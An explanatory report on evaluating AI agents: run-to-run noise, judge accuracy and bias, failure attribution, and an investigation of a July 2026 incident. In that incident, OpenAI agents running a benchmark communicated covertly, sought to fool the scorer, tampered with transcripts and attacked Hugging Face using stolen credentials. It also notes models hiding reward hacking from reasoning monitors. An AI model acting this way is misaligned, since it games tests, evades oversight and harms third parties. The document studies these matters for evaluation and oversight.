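In the refund example, each version attempted each task once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much single runs vary, using 60,000 traces from three models and two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with random sampling switched off. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so a published gain of 2 or 3 points may be only noise.

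*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran 15 models five times on each task and measured how consistent the results were. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, and three successes out of five score 0.04. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that scores 60% might solve the same 60% of tasks every time, or it might have a 60% chance on every task. Only in the first case can a developer avoid failures by not giving the agent the tasks it always fails.

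Picking each model's best run makes the comparison worse. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, Opus and Qwen both scored 0.80 in their best run, but Qwen couldn't repeat its result.

Repeating each task reduces the noise in an agent's answers, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks therefore give a less precise score than one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks. An agent comparing experiments should average the attempts at each task before it calculates the error.

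Miller advises against trying to get steadier scores by lowering a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. This changes the model's behaviour, so the test no longer measures the version that customers will use. It can also turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, which hides the uncertainty without removing it.

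### Several metrics and early stopping

The refund desk may also care about cost, speed, politeness and wrong payments. If an agent tests ten unrelated metrics at the 5% level and the two versions are equally good, there is a 40% chance that at least one metric shows a significant difference. The agent should therefore choose the main metric before the runs start and set limits for the others, such as no increase in wrong payments.

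Miller gives a fictional example in which the metrics seem to conflict:

| Test | Galleon's lead over Dreadnought | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought wins two tests out of three, but only Galleon's win on MATH is statistically significant. These results support the claim that Galleon is better on MATH, but leave the overall choice open. Miller goes too far in suggesting that a careful analyst would lean towards Galleon. HumanEval has only 164 questions, and its confidence interval includes a 7-point lead for Dreadnought. Combining Dreadnought's two wins by a standard method also gives p ≈ 0.03 in its favour, although choosing to combine them after seeing the results makes that figure look stronger than it is.

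An agent can also pick a false winner by checking results as they arrive and stopping at the first significant difference. Suppose it tests for significance after every 20 of the 200 tasks. If the two versions are equally good, it will still declare a winner in nearly a fifth of comparisons, even though each single check has an error rate of only 5%.

ZayxShawn's method, PACE, allows early stopping without this problem. It works like a bet that starts with a stake of 1 and uses only tasks that exactly one version solves. The stake grows by half when the new version wins a task and shrinks by half when the old one does. If neither version is better, the bet is fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. The agent accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, and eight wins in a row from the start are enough. In the refund example, 20 wins and 10 losses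 leave a stake of about 3.2, so the agent would reject B unless an early streak had already taken the stake to 20.

In tests with one large improvement hidden among other edits, PACE kept only that improvement, while 30% to 42% of the edits the simple rule kept were useless or harmful. When the hidden gain was a more modest 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average and the simple rule captured all 18. Eight wins are a fifth of a 40-problem set, so PACE can't confirm small gains without more data. The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so as many as five of a hundred useless changes could still get through. The experiments used small models and edits to a prompt, and ZayxShawn doesn't claim to have shown that the method works for agents that rewrite their own code.

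### Regressions behind an unchanged average

Suppose version C of the refund agent also solves 130 tasks, but it solves 15 that A failed and fails 15 that A solved. The average is the same, but 30 results have changed. Some of this is noise, since a task that A solves half the time will give a different result on half of all second attempts. The evaluating agent can find out how much by running A twice and comparing the two runs. If they also differ on about 30 tasks, there is no sign that C changed anything. If they differ on only six, C probably fixed some tasks and broke others.

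The agent can then check which kinds of task got worse, using groups it chose beforehand, such as suspected fraud. It should run both versions again on the 15 newly failed tasks, because some failures in a single run are bad luck. It should also read the traces of those failures, since one $400 refund for a $40 kettle may matter more than 15 harmless mistakes.

### Two research questions without a fixed metric

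Autoresearch works because Karpathy chose the question and the metric. In open-ended research, the agent also has to decide which experiments would answer the question and what their results mean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested this on two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on its model, and a separate computing budget. It couldn't look up the papers' findings because they weren't online. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

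One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without access to the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, needing human help only with logistics and one bug in the scaffold. Most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Despite the good engineering, the authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

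The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after tests on artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying another approach, it argued that no alarm using the model's internal signals could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude that no others would.

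Besides keeping a lucky change, an agent can make the opposite error and give up on a good one after a small test. In the refund example, a comparison on 40 tasks would detect a true 5-point gain only about 13% of the time, so an agent that dropped every idea without a significant result would drop most of its good ones.

The agent also proposed an alternative alarm that doesn't use internal signals. On artificial data, it scored 0.76 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it beat two existing methods. Its score fell to 0.60 on real data, where the agent didn't compare it with those methods. Nguyen thought the alarm largely copied earlier work.

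The agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. It picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "formal", and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. David Africa, who reviewed this paper, pointed out that the measure may be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing deeper has changed.

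The same agent handled one comparison well by giving a rival method the same training budget. It found that its own headline claim no longer held, and reported this. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in either run. Helper agents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught each case before the final draft. So the agents were fairly honest and often careful with individual results, but poor at choosing tests that could answer the question.

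The two agents also failed to use criticism. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and in about fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, and most of the same problems appeared. This agent did find and use a real dataset. But it spent its whole model budget in just over two days, mainly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

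Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to other approaches. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have encouraged the claim that no alarm was possible. These biases could have lowered the scores, but they don't explain flaws that a reader can check, such as concluding that no approach can work because six failed. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them on more papers.

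The AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human reviewers, including the hand-picked traits and the overgeneralised negative result. If such reviews are reliable, developers could use them to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

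## How accurate are evaluating agents, and how is that measured?

Measuring an evaluator's accuracy requires giving it a mix of good and bad cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. For traces, those answers usually come from people who read and label a sample.

### Checking an evaluator against people

Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing the sample after the evaluator has run, so that the sample can include passes and failures, every type of verdict, uncertain cases, and traces the evaluator didn't flag. This is called a stratified sample. A purely random sample of refund traces might contain no wrong payments. For very rare behaviour, they suggest starting with a broad scanner, such as one that flags any internet use, and having people pick out the cheating from the flagged traces.

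The people who label the traces should not know the evaluator's verdicts or what result the researcher hopes for, since either could influence them. The developer should also hold out some labelled traces and test the evaluator on them only when it is finished. Otherwise, each change to the prompt may improve the score only on the examples used to make that change.

On 400 labelled traces, the guide's own refusal scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting refusals and chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. The validation results prompted the researchers to widen the definition of an indirect refusal. They then compared the new version with the same validation set, so that comparison can't serve as a final test. Only one researcher labelled the traces, which the guide justifies by calling refusals relatively objective.

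The right measure of accuracy depends on whether the evaluator's question has a definite answer. If it does, as when the question is whether a tool call succeeded, one careful person can label the correct answers, and the developer can use precision, recall and specificity to describe the evaluator's errors. If the evaluator states its confidence, the developer can also check whether about 90% of its "90% sure" verdicts are right.

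People can disagree about whether a reply was rude, so several of them should label each reply, and the developer should first measure how well they agree. Raw agreement can mislead because two people who each call 95% of replies polite will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two people agree on 93% of replies, kappa is (0.93 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

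### When the people disagree

For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 on 400 customer service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on 86 programming runs averaging 120 steps. The researchers used a label only if at least two people agreed on it, which left about 8% of the programming runs without one. An evaluator's score therefore excludes some of the cases that people found hardest.

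Human labels also limit what a high score can show. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared an evaluating agent called Sauron with people on 2,586 criteria for 100 personal-assistant runs and found only 65 disagreements. When the researchers reviewed these, they found that Sauron had read the criterion more strictly than the people in 48 cases, often failing a run over one clause when people thought the criterion was satisfied overall. All but three of the 65 disagreements were about what the criterion meant rather than what had happened. An agent that was better at establishing what happened could therefore improve its score very little on this test. To score much higher, it would have to read criteria the way these people do, and other customers may read them differently.

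A validation result also applies only to the model, prompt and kind of trace that produced it. Dubois et al. advise validating the whole scanner again after a change of model, because models respond differently to the same rubric. Changing a model outside the evaluator can also affect its accuracy. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector that compares the text of a run with the text of successful runs. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customers and 0.547 when another model did, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

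### 10,000 traces, 100 of them bad

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 refund traces are bad, and that the evaluator has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 97%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

Of the 387 traces the evaluator flags, 90 are bad, so its precision is 23%. Its verdicts are correct for 96.9% of all traces, but an evaluator that flagged nothing would be correct for 99%, so accuracy is a poor measure when faults are rare. The evaluator is still useful, because a person can find 90 of the 100 bad traces by reading 387 instead of 10,000.

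Recall is harder to check than precision. Only 10 of the 9,613 unflagged traces are bad, so someone who labels a random sample of 300 will probably find none. But finding none is also compatible with up to 1% of the unflagged traces being bad. At 1%, the evaluator would have missed about 96 bad traces, and its recall would be only 48%.

Combining labels from flagged and unflagged traces without weighting them makes a recall estimate even less reliable. For example, if someone labels 100 traces from each group and finds 23 bad ones among the flagged and none among the unflagged, recall appears to be 100%. But the calculation has to be weighted, because each unflagged trace in the sample stands for 96 others and each flagged one for about four. A single bad trace among the unflagged would therefore lower the estimate to about 50%.

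### Correcting the flagged share

The evaluator flagged 3.87% of the traces, almost four times the true rate. If its recall and specificity are known, simple algebra can recover the true rate. Call the true share of bad traces θ, the recall r, the specificity s and the flagged share p. The flags consist of the bad traces it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ)

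Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

θ = (p + s − 1)/(r + s − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0087/0.87, which is 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models and estimates recall and specificity from human-labelled examples.

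When faults are rare, small errors in those estimates can greatly change the calculated fault rate. If the specificity is really 98%, the same 387 flags imply a rate of 2.1%. If it is 96%, the formula gives −0.15%, which is meaningless. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the result turns negative whenever the evaluator flags fewer traces than the assumed false-alarm rate would produce if no trace had a fault.

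*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with this by setting negative results to zero. It uses a judge model to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers are similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (its recall) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (its specificity). To get a confidence interval, the researchers randomly redrew the reviewed papers, the recall and the specificity 10,000 times, applied the formula each time and took the middle 95% of the results. The interval therefore includes uncertainty from both the small labelled set and the choice of papers.

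The formula also breaks down when recall and specificity add up to about 1, because its denominator is then close to zero. The evaluator is flagging bad and harmless traces at about the same rate, as Mohammadi's reply-only judge did on faults that left the reply unchanged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can then become very wide.

When an evaluator's recall is very low, a flagged share near zero is weak evidence about how many faults there are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model for transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. At that recall, the judge would miss all five bad traces in a set about a third of the time.

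Finally, the correction assumes that the evaluator makes errors at the same rate on the new traces as on the labelled ones. If a new version of the refund agent makes subtler mistakes, the evaluator's recall will fall and the corrected rate will be too low.

Labelling may also take more work than the correction is worth. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point requires labelling about 4,500 harmless traces (1.96² × 0.97 × 0.03/0.005²). A random sample of that size would include about 45 bad traces, and counting them would estimate the true rate of bad traces to within 0.3 points, while the corrected rate would be accurate only to within about 0.6 points.

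The PPI++ method, also covered in *Bias and Uncertainty*, makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the rate people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it if the evaluator flagged a larger or smaller share of the other traces than of the sample. In this example, that would reduce the variance by at most a fifth. For rare faults, an evaluator is more useful for finding cases than for estimating how many there are.

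### Spotting that something failed

An evaluator can detect that a run failed without identifying the cause, or identify the cause without finding the step where the run went wrong. Benchmarks measure these abilities separately, and the scores differ a lot.

Sanayei et al. ran two tests of whether evaluators notice failures. The first used the 2,586 human-labelled criteria, about 30% of which people had marked as unmet. For the second, they made 637 pairs of runs from other episodes and planted a fault in only one run of each pair. The faults included made-up claims, shortcuts and actions that silently failed to change anything. Planting faults avoids the problem of rare cases because the researchers know exactly how many faults there are.

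All the evaluators in this table ran on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Evaluator | F1 against human labels | Planted faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf, an agent that inspects the final state | 0.92 | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric, a judge model that reads the reply | 0.65 | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |

For the planted faults, the table shows versions of Gandalf and Autorubric that also received the full trace. They did much worse without it.

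In Sauron, one agent searches the trace and the final state of the environment, and proposes claims such as "the saved total is $1,147". A separate check compares each claim with its source, and a final step accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it. Removing access to the trace lowered the F1 score by 0.15. Giving the model the entire trace instead of letting it search raised the score by only 0.01 and tripled the cost.

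The largest differences came from runs where the agent's claims contradicted the final state. Autorubric's detection rate for these runs was 94 percentage points below its false-alarm rate, so it flagged nearly every run with accurate claims and hardly any with false ones. It had the whole trace but couldn't inspect the final state, and it apparently relied on the agent's claims.

Sauron's results are strong, but Scale AI helped build the system and tested it on Scale AI's own data, with runs from a single agent. Zhuge and colleagues designed Agent-as-a-Judge for code, so its poor score here doesn't contradict their results. Even Sauron's error rates would be a problem if faults were rare. In the example with 10,000 traces, it would flag 97 bad traces and 198 harmless ones, a precision of 33%.

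Naagarajan and Streif got much worse results when they used a judge model to detect silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing the task, reports no error and ends with a polite message. Only 64 of their 660 customer service runs succeeded. The judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, called 99% of the runs failures. About 90% of its verdicts would therefore be correct, even though they barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones. Ranking the runs by the judge's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.43, while ranking them by number of steps gave 0.72.

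The best detector measured how far the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, were from those in successful runs. It scored 0.79 overall, but only 0.62 on failures where no tool had reported an error. Larger judge models may do better than the Mistral one, but part of the problem was missing evidence, because success depended on the final state of a database that the judge couldn't see.

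### Naming the cause

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find and classify the errors in a trace. People annotated 841 errors in 148 traces, using about 20 categories such as formatting errors and poor retrieval. Most of the traces came from GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, and 31 came from SWE-bench. Each error belongs to a span, a recorded unit such as one model call or one tool call.

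The table gives scores for GAIA first and SWE-bench second:

| Evaluator | Category (F1) | Location | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one call (2025) | 0.39 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one call (2026) | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Sauron (2026) | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.10 |

The newer model was better at identifying the type of error, but as a single-call judge it was no better at locating it. Letting the model investigate improved both. The comparison between years is rough because Sanayei and colleagues standardised how the evaluators reported locations. Sauron cost about twice as much as the single-call judge on this test.

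*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports location scores of 0.82 on GAIA and 0.86 on SWE-bench. Its framework has GPT-5.4 check each span separately and also assess the run as a whole. With a single call, the same model scored 0.29 and 0.07, even after the researchers excluded traces too long for it. The researchers work for Deepchecks, the company behind the framework.

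Their scores look much higher than Sauron's, but the two papers define location accuracy differently. Madvil and colleagues measure the share of reported errors that match a human annotation, while Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of annotated errors that the evaluator found. An evaluator that reported only one obvious error could get 100% on the first measure, and one that flagged every span could get 100% on the second. To rank the two systems, somebody would have to run both and report both measures for each.

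An evaluating agent is unlikely to get a perfect score on TRAIL because the benchmark's labels are inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues describe a run where a model kept calling a tool with badly formed arguments. The annotators attributed the same mistake to the tool call in steps 4 and 5 but to the model call in steps 6 and 7. Some categories also overlap. When one agent skipped a planned search and made up an answer, the annotators labelled this behaviour both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance".

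### Naming the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an evaluator can identify the agent responsible for a multi-agent system's failure and the decisive step. Its benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs labelled by experts, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Of these, 126 came from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one with longer traces. The original study reported an accuracy in identifying the step of 25.5% for the automatically generated systems and 8.8% for the hand-built one.

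*FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps. Its scores show how much harder it is to name the step than the agent:

| | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Hand-built system | 73.0% | 29.1% |

The best single model in that paper, Claude Sonnet 4, found the exact step in 38.8% and 18.9% of cases. A stronger model may not help much by itself. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gave the task directly to a range of models and found that larger ones were not clearly better. The commercial models it tested did only modestly better than much smaller open ones on the hand-built system.

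Exact accuracy can be too strict, because a developer will probably still find the problem if an evaluator picks step 14 and the labeled step is 15. *DeFA* (2026) therefore also reports how often the answer is within one or three steps of the label, and *FALAT* reports that its wrong answers are typically close to the right one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions the assumption that there is a single correct answer, and has experts give several valid explanations for a failure.

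High step accuracy can also mean very little. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer service runs, a rule that always named the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, so there was no fatal mistake to find, and by convention the step where the agent stopped was labeled instead. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

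Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best fixed rule, such as always choosing the first, middle or last step. For example, a method with 70% accuracy beats a rule with 67% accuracy by 3 points. None of the methods they tested beat the rule on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems still clearly beat it on other data.

Planting errors gives more certain labels. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs, each made by adding one error to a successful run, and its creators kept only errors that made the run fail (*ReCast*, 2026). But a planted error may look out of place, so a model can spot it without understanding the run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such cues in Who&When Pro. On another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. The classifier did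 better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors but worse on natural ones, so a different mixture would have changed the ranking. The paper suggests also reporting a judge's accuracy on the traces where a predictor that uses only these cues fails.

### How large are the biases?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the best-known measurements, taken from models comparing pairs of chatbot answers. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model 24%. When an answer was padded with reworded repeats of its own list, GPT-4 rated the padded version higher in 9% of cases, and two weaker models did in 91%. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher, though the data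 were too limited to prove that this was self-preference.

Those models are obsolete, and the sizes of the biases probably differ for current ones. Dubois et al. note that biases towards longer answers and towards a model's own text also vary between datasets, so developers should measure them on their own data. The simplest remedy for order bias is to run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

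Manglik and colleagues offer newer evidence on self-preference. Claude Opus 4.6 judged reports from several systems that also ran on Opus 4.6. When GPT-5.4 judged the same reports, its rankings correlated with those from Opus at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.77 on the three benchmarks. This agreement doesn't rule out self-preference, because a bias towards Opus would have helped all these systems about equally. Running Insights Generator on a different model, GLM-5.3 Flash, provided a better test. The Opus judge preferred Insights Generator's reports to those of the four rival Opus systems in every comparison. The test was small, with only one report per system on each benchmark, but any preference for Opus was too weak to decide the result.

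Developers can reduce the risk by using a different model as the judge. UK AISI's *Scanners* page shows how to set the scanning model separately from the model being evaluated. Using a different model is less effective if the two models were trained on similar data.

Naagarajan and Streif found that failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks. An evaluator that reads traces and distrusts long ones would therefore look accurate on the airline tasks but do slightly worse than guessing on the retail tasks.

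Evaluators also make claims that their evidence doesn't support. When Sanayei and colleagues removed the check that compares each of Sauron's claims with its source, the F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.93, nearly doubling its distance from a perfect score. The system also cost 40% less without the check. Nearly all the check's benefit came from claims that required interpretation, such as whether a passage explains why a customer overspent. Another model has to judge whether the passage supports a claim like that, while ordinary software can compare a quoted number with the original.

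### Do panels of judges help?

If three judges each err on 10% of traces, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. If the judges still err on 10% of traces each, but on 8% all three accept the same false claim and only their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 8.1%, compared with 10% for a single judge.

Requiring evaluators to agree also helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the example with 10,000 traces, suppose a second evaluator has the same recall and specificity as the first, and a trace is flagged only when both flag it. If their errors are independent, they flag 81 bad traces and about 9 harmless ones, and precision rises from 23% to 90%. If the second evaluator repeats 200 of the first one's 297 false alarms, precision is only about 30%.

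Real judges probably fall between these extremes, but their agreement doesn't show where. The high correlations between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could mean that both identified the better reports, or that both scored the same style highly. The two agents in the neuroscience study agreed more closely with each other than with the human expert. Naagarajan and Streif also cite a study of agents that falsely claim success, in which no pairing of five judges with five prompting strategies had an AUROC above 0.65. Voting can't make up for evidence that all the judges lack.

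A developer can estimate the benefit of a panel by running it on human-labelled traces and counting how often the judges are wrong together. Giving the judges different evidence may help more than using different models. Sauron's claim checker can run on the same model as its investigator, but it sees only the claim and the source, so the investigator's earlier reasoning doesn't influence it. At the refund desk, one evaluator could read the trace while another checked the payments ledger. Dubois and colleagues also suggest using panels to find unclear cases. A person can read the traces on which the judges disagree, although this won't reveal errors the judges share.

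### Reasoning text as evidence

The text that a model writes before it acts can help an evaluator a great deal. It showed, for instance, that GPT-5.2 had remembered a parameter from a later version of the software. But a model can act for reasons it doesn't write down. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide signs of reward hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

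An admission of cheating in the reasoning text is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose that agents cheat in 10% of runs and admit it in half of those. When the reasoning text contains no admission, the probability of cheating falls from 10% to 5.3%. If agents admit it in only a tenth of the runs where they cheat, the probability falls only to 9.1%. An evaluator that doesn't know how often agents cheat or how often they admit it can't treat the lack of an admission as proof of honest work.

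## What happened when agents analysed a large real incident?

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The investigators had to rely on other agents to find out what went wrong, without the known answers that a benchmark has for each trace.

The attack grew out of a test that OpenAI began on 7 July, when it started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent must use one particular software flaw to extract a secret flag from a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found that they could leave each other messages in a system for installing software. Within four hours of the first message on their main board, they had confirmed a way to calculate the flag for any task. However, they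 had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version had no such check, so submitting the flags would have worked. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

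### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI gave access to three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was working for METR under contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

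They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files. A transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read. Even at an average of one million tokens, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would have needed about 30 years to read all the transcripts.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed them 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to go through 1.3 billion tokens in under four minutes. But a single agent could hold only a tiny part of the material at once, so the analysis agents often directed large trees of sub-agents. The main steps were:

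1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through the full set of transcripts twelve times, looking each time for one kind of behaviour, such as an attempt to warn a human. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. For each of these searches, an analysis agent read the top-rated entries and some random ones, sent sub-agents back to the transcripts with questions, and wrote up how common the behaviour was.
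3. The transcripts gave only rough start and end times, so the agents wrote software to date each action. It found moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages that agents had written or read. By matching these across transcripts, the investigators could see who had proposed a project and who had taken it up. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by project.

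The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

### Checking the agents' work

The most useful check was whether the investigators had the right transcripts. They took random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and an analysis agent could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Most of the activity was therefore missing from the transcripts, so OpenAI put together a much larger set.

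On the third visit, an analysis agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them. It linked six more to an agent but not to a specific action (the report's table lists seven), and found no author for the remaining one. The investigators concluded that their transcripts covered the agents that wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. This is slightly overconfident, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of just under 95%. The analysis agent was also told to keep trying creative methods if it failed, which could produce a few false matches. But a person can confirm an exact match by opening the transcript, so the main result is fairly solid. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended early, the investigators estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the board activity.

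To test the estimated times, the software hid a time it knew, estimated it from the surrounding ones and compared the two. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because agents tended to check the time in bursts, so a hidden time often had known times close to it. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI separately looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

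The investigators also read many of the messages and parts of the transcripts themselves. Their agents had chosen most of these passages, which were hard to understand without a lot of context. The investigators tried to get the agents to present their evidence clearly enough to check. They concentrated on the most important claims and ran out of time for the rest. For three of the twelve searches, they couldn't read or use much of the analysis.

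### What the agents got wrong

Wijk and colleagues list several mistakes by the analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting and found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims were wrong. The reports were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, adds in a post on X that they were often overconfident.

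Some results depended heavily on how a model interpreted the question. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at about 50%. Terra was so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs that the investigators merged the two categories.

The strangest errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another analysis agent, asked by the investigators to review the case, said the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the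 message board the other attackers used. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares this to going easy on a bank robber because the rest of the gang had agreed to the robbery.

Wijk and colleagues think different prompts could have reduced many of these problems, and their own changes helped somewhat. But they believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

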